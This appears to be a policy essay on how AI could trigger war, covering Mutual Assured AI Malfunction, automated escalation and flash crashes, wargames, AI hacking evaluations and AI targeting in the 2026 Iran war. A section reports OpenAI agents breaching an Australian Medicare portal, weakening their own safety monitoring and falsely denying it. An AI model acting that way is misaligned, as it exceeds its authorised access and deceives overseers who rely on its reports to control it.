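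Uncertainty about what AGI will do may make the pressure to attack especially strong, but it may also discourage leaders from running great risks against a danger they cannot measure, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of another RAND paper. Burdette and three RAND colleagues later included preventive war in their article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. In its summary of the article, RAND advises readers not to lose sleep over the possibility of such a war.

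### What nuclear history suggests

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed Iraq would use to make nuclear weapons. Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. It then expanded a secret uranium enrichment program, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or gave Saddam Hussein more reason to want one.

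The United States considered a preventive attack on China's nuclear weapons program in the early 1960s. President John F. Kennedy's officials tried to find out whether the Soviet Union would take part or tolerate it. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation, and China carried out its first test the following month. The United States decided against attacking even though it had an enormous nuclear advantage, so a similar attack on China today would be much harder to justify.

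Stuxnet, a computer program that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged perhaps a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran replaced the centrifuges, continued to enrich uranium, and did not go to war over the sabotage.

The two attacks that went ahead were on countries without nuclear weapons, and neither ended the nuclear programme it targeted. An AI project might recover even more quickly, because a developer can store copies of its model weights in many places and keep training on other chips.

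Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless activity, but they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think a government would be most likely to take a comparable risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. Kennedy had photographs of the missile sites in Cuba, yet he still chose a naval blockade over an air strike. A government worried about an AI project would probably have much weaker evidence.

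### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, a state that tries to achieve AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable its project before it succeeds.

A state that builds superintelligence would have its rivals at its mercy if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project early, and Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be relatively easy. Frontier training depends on very large data centres, which nobody can currently defend against hypersonic missiles, and on companies that spies and hackers can penetrate. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the leading AI powers are already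 in a state of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They think MAIM could deter a bid for dominance without a treaty, as long as each state recognises how vulnerable its projects are.

The paper sets out a ladder of responses that a state could climb if milder measures failed:

1. Espionage against the rival's developers and facilities.
2. Covert sabotage, which makes a project perform badly without revealing that anyone has interfered.
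3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical strikes on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, such as attacks on many data centres or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They want states to get better at cyber sabotage so that they will not need missiles.

Hendrycks and colleagues set several conditions for keeping MAIM stable. Each state must be able to tell a bid for dominance from a data centre running ordinary services, at first by spying and later through inspections. Each must also know which actions would provoke which responses, so that neither side mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. AI projects must remain vulnerable, so they want an understanding against fortifying data centres, similar to the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the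 Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each remained exposed to the other's weapons. They would also place large data centres far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, which might not respond to threats. They intend the standoff to last only until states can establish better ways of checking on each other.

Under MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, a state acts before its rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM therefore needs neither retaliation nor proof of who was responsible, since the prospect of sabotage can deter a state even if that state would never identify the saboteur.

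Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the original paper does not make clear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. There is some evidence against it as a prediction. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier companies are planning for AI systems that conduct AI research without human help, which MAIM should deter. Yet neither Hendrycks and Khoja nor their critics point to a case of a state disabling a frontier AI project. The companies apparently do not expect sabotage, or do not expect it to do enough damage to change their plans.

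### Can governments see what they need to see?

MAIM requires governments to know a good deal about their rivals' projects. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives four reasons to doubt that they can:

- Chips and data centres are only a rough guide to progress, because better algorithms can make up for a shortage of hardware. China's DeepSeek developed its R1 model for much less than American frontier models cost, and its release in January 2025 surprised senior officials in Washington.
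- Progress may come in bursts that are over before an intelligence agency can understand them.
- Development takes place in many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States, and some of them have several sites.
- Spying to monitor a project looks much like spying to steal from it, so closer observation may itself increase tension.

A government could therefore miss a breakthrough, or it could sabotage a harmless project. Arnold gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that it is racing to superintelligence. False alarms like this could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that one in twenty large projects is a bid for dominance, and that an agency identifies 90 percent of these but also raises the alarm about 10 percent of the harmless ones. About two-thirds of its alarms would be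 false.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They think MAIM would help because the fear of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the uncertainty, but it is less convincing about the period before inspections begin. If both governments regard sabotage as the normal response to an alarm, false alarms will lead to attacks more often. Much therefore depends on developing tools for observing a rival's computing power.

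### Where would the red lines be?

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. They find that MAIM lacks four of them and are unsure about the other three. One of the missing features is an obvious red line. A nuclear attack clearly calls for a response, but AI improves gradually, and no single step may seem important enough to justify sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the original paper does name a red line, an "intelligence recursion". The term means fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to research in which AI helps people. They agree that a threshold such as "AGI" would be too vague, but they also argue that deterrence can work without an exact line. For example, American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has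 tried to find out how destructive the attack would have to be.

A power grid failure is obvious, but a laboratory could automate the last parts of its research without any visible event. AI agents already do much of the engineering on their successors, so the change from assisted to autonomous research is likely to be gradual. Still, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that AI systems improving their successors autonomously could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time at months to years. If it proves shorter, they would set earlier red lines with a wider margin of safety and rely on inspections to enforce them.

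A threat is easier to understand if it enforces a rule that both sides already know. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage distinguishes pre-emptive strikes from threats that enforce well-defined safety and security standards. He proposes graduated responses to violations, starting with measures such as restricting access to chips and imposing tariffs. A coalition of states that complied with these standards would threaten military action only in extreme cases. This would make MAIM more predictable, but it would require much of the cooperation that MAIM is supposed to make possible.

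### What if the target is hard to destroy?

Sabotage might also fail. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state could rebuild a damaged data centre, move its training elsewhere, spread it over many sites, or put it underground. A government that doubted an attack would work could hardly threaten one convincingly.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a powerful state could also interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state that fortified its project would also use up resources it needed for research and reveal that it was determined to go ahead.

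RAND researchers recommend almost the opposite. Burdette and Demelash, as Clark quotes them, advise building dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that an attack on a few sites could not stop development. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, and that it prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever develops it first.

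The worked example helps explain the disagreement. If hardening cut the rival's chance of success from 50 percent to 10 percent, attacking would be worth 1 − c. Waiting is always worth at least 1, so the rival would never gain by attacking. But hardening takes years, and a rival that sees its chance to attack disappearing has a reason to attack before the work is complete. It would be safer to begin hardening well before anyone seems close to superintelligence than to rush it in the middle of a race.

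Protecting a project well could also leave a rival with only options worse than sabotage or theft. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting foreign projects or stealing their best models. Supporters of resilience can reply that such a war would be suicidal as long as nuclear deterrence held. The two sides thus partly disagree about whether a country with an AI lead could defeat a rival's nuclear forces.

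### Would the threat make anyone stop?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the MAIM proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether even a believable threat of sabotage would deter a state. The state would lose its AI programme whether it gave in or carried on and was sabotaged, so it may see little reason to give in.

The threat to destroy a rival's AI project is a weak deterrent unless sabotage is almost certain to succeed or brings some further penalty. Let V be the value of completing the project, k the investment lost if a rival sabotages it, and s the chance that sabotage succeeds. If stopping is worth nothing, the state continues unless s is greater than V / (V + k). With V = 50 and k = 5, sabotage would need about a 91 percent chance of success to make the state stop. If sabotage also brought a punishment of 45, raising the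 total loss to 50, a chance just above 50 percent would be enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. If rivals direct their threats at the most dangerous methods, the state may choose safer ones. It may also have to spend heavily on protection. If it rejects inspections and ignores several rounds of limited sabotage, its rivals will learn that it is hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that a state facing such resistance would continue no matter what.

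These benefits are real, but most of them come from slowing a rival and learning about it, which falls short of the original promise of a standoff in which nobody dares to try for dominance. The last benefit also depends on how the rival sees the sabotage. A government that hardens its laboratories after an attack may be planning to dominate others or may be reacting to the attack, and outsiders cannot tell which.

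### The risk of escalation

Sabotage could also lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, and if American officials expected that choice, the threat of sabotage would not work.

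Rehman and colleagues also call a threat to sabotage another country's AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one upsetting the balance. They expect international norms to change as officials understand the danger, and think an agreed ladder of responses would prevent a small act of sabotage from turning into a large conflict.

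Today, governments treat AI training as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an act of war. These norms would have to change in both countries before a victim accepted sabotage as self-defence by the attacker. If they changed only in the attacker's country, the attacker would underestimate the victim's response.

Each side may also attack because it expects the other to attack first. Arnold describes how a government that thinks it is close to superintelligence may expect sabotage and decide to sabotage its rival first, knowing that its rival is thinking the same way. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM "a sort of hyperactive Mutually Assured Destruction" because of this constant danger of pre-emption.

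The danger of a preventive attack is smaller if the target's means of sabotage can survive it. A country that loses a data centre still has its missiles and hackers, so it can retaliate against the attacker's data centres. Striking first would then destroy both projects instead of giving the attacker a lead. This form of second-strike capability would weaken as countries came to depend on their most advanced AI for cyber operations. If the same data centre trained the next model and ran a country's cyber forces, an attack on it could remove much of the country's ability to respond.

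### How state ownership changes the calculation

Most frontier laboratories belong to private companies. If a government took one over, the laboratory would become a more obvious military target. A commercial data centre may serve hospitals, banks and millions of ordinary customers while it trains models, whereas a guarded government facility with a military budget would probably have fewer civilian uses. An attacker could therefore more easily argue that the laws of war allowed a strike on the government facility.

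A single project might also be easier to disable. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if the United States ran a "Manhattan Project" at a desert compound, rivals could easily see it from space and attack it before it succeeded. The remote location would protect civilians, but it would also give an attacker one less reason for restraint. Their own advice to put data centres far from cities would have the same two effects.

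An attack on a state facility is more clearly an act of war than an attack on a private company. If foreign hackers damage a company's systems, its government can treat the attack as a crime, impose sanctions or say nothing in public. Such limited responses would be much harder if the attack destroyed a government laboratory or killed officials. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, groups the ways of preventing attacks on AI projects into making attacks fail, threatening punishment and offering rewards for restraint. State ownership should make threats to punish open attacks more believable, but it would do much less against covert sabotage, because the victim might not know whom to punish.

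The worked example shows how these effects could combine. If p is the attacker's chance of success, an attack is worthwhile only if its expected cost is at most 10p − 1. Suppose that merging several private projects into one state project raises p from 0.4 to 0.6, which raises this limit from 3 to 5. If state ownership also raises the expected cost of an open strike from 2 to 6, an open strike is no longer worthwhile. But if the cost of covert sabotage stays at 2, sabotage becomes more attractive. A government takeover could therefore make open strikes less likely and covert sabotage more likely.

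A covert attack on a state project could be mistaken for preparation for war if the laboratory shared networks with the armed forces or the intelligence services. Officials who discovered an intruder might have to decide how to respond before they knew whether it was only trying to delay a training run.

A rival might also underestimate the retaliation an attack would provoke. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* suggests that Chinese leaders might expect to stop an American project with a limited conventional attack, or even a small nuclear one, without provoking full-scale nuclear retaliation. They could hope that a president would not sacrifice American cities to avenge a laboratory. But the president would have taken over the laboratory because it was vital to national security, and might feel obliged to show that attacking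 it was a terrible mistake.

State ownership would make it legally easier to give in to a threat, because a government can order its own laboratory to stop a training run but might need new legal powers to stop a private company. Giving in could be harder politically. Wildeford and Delaney note that opponents could portray a deal made under the threat of sabotage as giving in to blackmail, and a president who had staked national prestige on the project would be especially vulnerable to that charge.

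Soft nationalization may be particularly risky because it leaves a laboratory's status unclear. A rival may regard a private laboratory that works closely with intelligence agencies and the military as part of the state, as some Chinese analysts already do with Anthropic. The laboratory's own government may not have said whether it would treat an attack on the company as an attack on the country. The rival then has a reason to attack but no clear warning of the consequences. Both governments could reduce this danger by stating in advance how they would respond to sabotage of a private laboratory, without taking ownership of it.

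Sabotage could also cause the government takeover it was meant to prevent. After a foreign attack, officials who had been content to let a company run its own laboratory would have a strong argument for putting it under military protection. The project might lose months of work, but it would resume with more money, more secrecy and a government committed to finishing it.

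## Fast interaction between automated military and cyber systems

Two countries' automated forces could start fighting without either government choosing to, because each side's system would respond to the other's before anyone had worked out what was happening.

Suppose a patrol drone swerves towards a rival's warship because of a sensor fault. The ship's defence system classifies the swerve as an approach and points a targeting radar at the drone. Software on the drone's side treats the radar as preparation to fire and jams it. The ship's system treats the jamming as the start of an attack and launches a missile. Each response follows a reasonable rule of self-defence, and the whole sequence could take less than a minute. An officer on either side would mostly see hostile acts by the other side.

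Engineers call a system "tightly coupled" when a failure in one part spreads to the next with little time for anyone to step in. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, applied this idea to war in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security. He argues that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems may be rare but are inevitable in the long run. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a leaky seal set off a chain of failures and automatic responses within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open.

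The interaction between two rival automated forces would be harder to understand than a power plant, because nobody designs or tests the two together and each side hides how its own systems work. Scharre also points out that people tend to make different mistakes, whereas thousands of machines with the same flaw can all make the same mistake at once. A government that ran its forces on a single model from a national project would be more exposed to this kind of failure than one that bought models from several developers.

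### A simple model of escalation

Suppose each reply in an exchange is g times as strong as the action it answers. The nth reply is then gⁿ times as strong as the first incident. If one reply comes every minute and g is 1.2, the reply at 30 minutes is about 237 times as strong as the first incident. If g is 0.9, it is about 4 percent as strong.

Even if neither government wants escalation, g can be above 1. For example, if both have set their systems to respond in kind but the sensors overestimate every attack by 20 percent, each response will be 1.2 times as strong as the attack that prompted it.

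The table shows how an incident of strength 1 would develop under different rules. Unless otherwise stated, each reply is 1.2 times as strong as the last, and replies come one minute apart.

| Rule | Strength after 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 237 |
| Replies come only every ten minutes | 1.7 |
| One side never replies with a strength above 5 | Between 5 and 6 |
| One side replies at 0.8 times, the other at 1.2 | 0.5 |
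| Ten-minute pause after ten replies, then no change | 38 |
| Ten-minute pause after ten replies, then both sides reply at 0.9 times | 2.2 |

Delay leaves g unchanged, but it gives people time to find the mistake before much has happened. A pause does the same, but its effect lasts only if someone changes the systems' instructions before they restart. One side can also limit the escalation on its own. If it caps its own replies at 5, the other side's replies level off at 6. If it answers each blow with a somewhat weaker one, the exchange dies down even if the other side keeps overreacting.

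A minimum threshold that made the system ignore anything weaker than 2 would end this exchange at once, but the system would still respond to an accident of strength 3. An enemy could also learn the threshold and stay just below it.

The model leaves out that real forces run out of missiles and that commanders cannot measure the strength of an attack so precisely. It is most useful for showing how much depends on speed. If replies came every second instead of every minute, the unrestricted exchange would grow 237 times stronger in half a minute, long before an officer who needed two minutes to understand the first alarm could intervene.

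### The flash crash of 2010

The best-documented accident of this kind happened in a financial market on May 6, 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Staff of the two main market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated the crash and published their findings that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) collects these findings.

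Prices were already falling because of worries about European debt when a mutual fund started a program to sell $4.1 billion of E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. The program set its pace by the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In the U.S. Senate hearing *Examining the Efficiency, Stability, and Integrity of the U.S. Capital Markets* (2011), Senator Jack Reed called this "a vicious feedback loop". The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 700 points.

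A five-second pause stopped the fall in the E-Mini. Many traders leave standing orders to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and one such sale can trigger the next. The CFTC explains that the exchange's computers briefly halt trading when they detect such a chain. According to CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, the pause brought buyers back by letting traders enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the official inquiry also found that prices steadied when trading resumed.

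The pause covered only the futures market. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and a few traded for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most extreme prices.

Regulators then introduced circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a share if its price moves too fast, but these did not end the accidents. Senator Carl Levin told the hearing that shares in at least 15 companies had suddenly crashed since the trial of the new rules began, and that a former Nasdaq executive put the number at five such crashes a week on that exchange.

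### How far the "flash war" analogy holds

Scharre warned in *Foreign Policy* (2018) of a possible "flash war", in which automated military systems escalate a conflict much as trading programs escalated the 2010 stock market flash crash. He noted that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that halt trading.

The 2010 flash crash is a good comparison for how automated military systems could escalate a conflict, but it makes the escalation look easier to stop than it would be. The futures exchange paused E-Mini trading for everyone at once, so no trader lost anything by waiting. A government that switched off its own defences for five seconds would have to trust its enemy not to attack during that time. Buyers also returned to the market because low prices offered them a profit, and nobody would have a similar incentive to calm a battle. Finally, a government cannot reverse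 the sinking of a ship the way an exchange can cancel a trade.

Deception also makes fast interaction between automated systems more dangerous in war than in financial markets. Levin complained of traders who placed and withdrew thousands of phony orders to move prices. Regulators can punish traders for this, but armies are expected to deceive each other. An enemy that knew how a defence system classified threats might provoke it into firing, to make its owner look like the aggressor or waste missiles.

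Physical distance slows wars down, however. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that an exchange of missile salvoes might take several hours and even a lightning invasion would take days. AI will not make aircraft and missiles fly much faster. He expected it to take 30 or 40 years for fighting on land, at sea and in the air to become too fast for humans to control on a large scale, though it may happen sooner given how quickly AI has advanced. For now, the analogy best fits short-range missile defence and computer networks.

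The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, has published a proposal for battlefield circuit breakers. Military AI would automatically lose some of its freedom to act once fighting passed a set intensity, which would give commanders time to assess the situation. A country could install these on its own forces without an outside authority to enforce them, and the cap in the table suggests they could work even if the enemy had none. But if a breaker weakened defences, an enemy would have a reason to trigger it on purpose. It would be safer to restrict attacks on new targets but not the interception of incoming missiles. The restrictions would also have to last much longer than five seconds, because commanders would need to find out what had happened and contact the other side.

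### What wargames have found

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak et al., 2020) was an early attempt to study the problem with a wargame. In a simulated conventional crisis, human players commanded crewed and uncrewed forces and could choose how much autonomy to give them. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

The players also showed resolve by switching systems to a more autonomous mode. This signal impresses an opponent because it makes the sender's forces harder to restrain, so a government that only wants to look determined also makes an accident more likely. The researchers thought that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially attempts to calm things down. If software recognises threats but misses concessions, it will not respond less forcefully when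 the other side does.

A single exploratory game can show that an outcome is possible but not how likely it is. The study also predates language models that can act as agents. Current models interpret words far better than the software of 2020 did, though the intent of a ship that turns away without explanation may still be hard to infer.

*Algorithmic Stability*, a later study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports less worrying results from crisis games run as a randomised trial in early 2023. The organisers varied what players knew about how far a rival great power had built AI into its forces. This had no observable effect on the players' strategy, and they generally tried to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools regardless of the rival's capabilities. The result is good evidence that people do not panic merely because an opponent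 has AI, but it is much weaker evidence about a flash war, in which escalation would begin before people had chosen a strategy.

CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game about drones and uncrewed vessels operating close to Chinese ones. Breaking Defense reports that the existing rules for avoiding collisions at sea and in the air are ambiguous or do not apply to uncrewed craft. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China rejected them, or agreed to them and then broke them. This agrees with the model, in which restraint by one side is enough to keep an exchange from growing without limit. Restraint also has little downside here, because a drone that keeps its distance is no easier to attack.

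Researchers have since begun running games in which AI systems play the states. League and Dawson, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, discuss one in which AI players represented two nuclear-armed states. They argue that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate when they do, and propose running games many times under controlled conditions, changing one variable at a time. Most such experiments cast language models as leaders or advisers, which is a different problem from two weapon systems reacting to each other in seconds. The public evidence on that narrower problem still consists mainly of accidents in other industries and a few games with human players.

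### Cyber operations

Flight times and ammunition stocks don't slow down cyberattacks. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Russian cyberattacks had in some cases taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure within seconds. He expects that whoever waits for a human decision in cyberspace will lose, so attackers and defenders there will hand control to machines much sooner than armies will.

AI's ability to attack networks grew very quickly in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. By December, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network without human help in every completed run. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this network had stronger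 security and no deliberately planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt on it.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts to hack a test network. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the fastest took five hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The conditions were favourable because the institute running the test had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

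*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that the success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any of the most difficult ones.

Five hours is slow compared with the flash crash, and a competent security team might notice an intruder in that time. Speed becomes a bigger problem once the intruder is inside. A state could use AI to gain access to hundreds of networks over several months, then disrupt them all within minutes. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that hidden cyberattacks had already compromised its forces. Both sides might then expect to win.

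Automated cyber defence can add to the danger if it acts outside the defender's own networks. Disconnecting an infected computer, repairing it and restoring its files does not provoke a response from the attacker's systems, but breaking into the attacker's network to trace or disable the source starts an exchange. It may also hit the wrong target, because attackers often work through computers they have taken over in other countries. A government that limited automated responses to its own networks would retaliate somewhat more slowly, but would have much less reason to fear a runaway exchange.

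### Accidents that look like orders

Cyber incidents can now begin without a human attacker. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents had misbehaved, most of them from May or June. In June one agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

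In October OpenAI described two more recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Newer models may misbehave less often. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But the number of agents in use is also growing, so even a low rate of misbehaviour can produce frequent incidents.

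Australia is an American ally, and OpenAI is a private company. Suppose instead that an agent from a US government laboratory had entered a Chinese military hospital's records during a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese officials would see an American state system inside a military network. The intrusion would look much the same whether or not anyone had ordered it, and the United States would call it an accident either way. That might not be much of a legal defense, because under the usual rules of international law a state is responsible for what its own agencies do even when they exceed their instructions.

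The developer's government could influence events more by how it acts in the first hours than by its later statements. Suppose Chinese officials at first think the intrusion is equally likely to have been ordered or accidental. They expect a government to report a real accident within a day 80 percent of the time, but to report an ordered attack as an accident only 10 percent of the time. A prompt report would lower their estimate that the intrusion was ordered from 50 percent to 11 percent. No report within a day would raise it to 82 percent. On these invented figures, a delay like the one over the Medicare breach would be very damaging.

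Promptly reporting an accident is convincing only if attackers rarely make false reports. If attackers were as likely to report an accident as governments that had really had one, a rival that put the chance of an accident at 50 percent would have no reason to change its estimate. The developer's government would then have to offer evidence that is harder to fake, such as detailed records of the AI agent's instructions and actions. A private company could give these records to an outside investigator. A state laboratory would often have to reveal secret systems to do the same, and the rival might still suspect that it had edited the records.

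An agent may also falsely deny what happened, as OpenAI's did. Officials who relied on such a denial might assure a rival in good faith that nothing had happened. If the rival then found evidence to the contrary, it would take the mistake for a lie.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about a crisis called the "Robot Insurgency". The participants most wanted the ability to analyse AI and cyber incidents quickly, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan made before the crisis began. Resilience would help whatever the cause, because a government whose hospitals and power grid keep working can wait for the analysis. Governments might also be able to send early reports through the channel for AI incidents that the United States announced after talks with China in September 2026.

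### Could automation leave leaders more time?

Some scholars think automation could make crises safer. Rendall and colleagues cite Sarah Kreps, among others, for the view that AI could reduce misperception and miscalculation because it might be less prone to the emotions and mental limits that distort human decisions. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Michael Horowitz, Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued that autonomous systems, properly used, could make nuclear operations more reliable and give decision-makers more time in a crisis.

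If missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, and detecting them, checking the data and briefing the president takes 15, the president has 15 minutes to decide. If automation cuts those steps to five minutes, the president has 25. Better sensors could also check an alarm against several independent sources, making false alarms easier to recognise. Scharre suggests building an AI system whose only task is to argue that an alarm is false, for instance by checking whether somebody has loaded a training tape or launched a research rocket.

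This argument is strongest where the machine only gives information to a person. It also assumes that leaders will spend the extra minutes thinking. Scharre writes that the US Army wants to shorten the time between spotting a target and giving its location to the artillery, which now takes hours and might eventually take minutes. The purpose of saving time in that case is to fire sooner. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders under pressure may face so much AI-generated data that they misjudge the situation anyway.

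A rival cannot easily tell whether a government is using AI to speed up warning or attack. Both may depend on the same satellites, networks and software, and a secret state project would reveal little about either. If Chinese commanders see only that American forces now react in minutes, they may automate their own responses to keep up, and the Americans could lose the time they had gained.

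## AI advice in military and political decisions

A leader who gains a few minutes in a crisis will probably spend some of them reading what AI has prepared. Suppose a satellite photographs a Chinese missile base during a confrontation over Taiwan. Image-recognition software labels twelve trucks as missile launchers. Another program combines the pictures with intercepted radio signals and adds the trucks to a list of possible targets. An analyst asks a language model what the trucks' movement means, and the model estimates a 50 percent chance of an attack. Staff officers then use the model to draft three responses, and the president picks one from a one-page summary.

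A person has made the decision, but software has shaped the facts and the choices. If each of the four steps is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right only about 81 percent of the time. An early mistake also affects the later steps. If the trucks are really fuel tankers, the forecast and the three responses all address an attack that nobody is planning.

The forecast matters most for strategic stability. Suppose the president's threshold for striking first, in Ellsberg's model, is a 40 percent chance of an enemy attack, and the president's own estimate is 30 percent. If the AI's forecast is 50 percent and the president gives both estimates equal weight, the combined estimate equals the threshold. If the president gives the AI's forecast any more weight, striking first looks better than waiting.

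Armed forces already use AI for the early steps of military decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) mentions Ukraine's Delta, which combines data from battlefield sensors, and Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which recommended targets in Gaza.

### Maven and the Minab school strike

The main American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir. Before 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days.

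Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners had probably chosen many of these targets before the war, so the 86-second average does not measure how long anyone had to consider each one. Even a low error rate matters at that scale. If one entry in 100 is out of date, a list of 1,000 contains ten wrong targets.

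On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg's sources, officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The newsletter's headline goes too far, because the officials named AI as one of several causes and the Pentagon has not published the review.

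Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, which is plausible because Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model.

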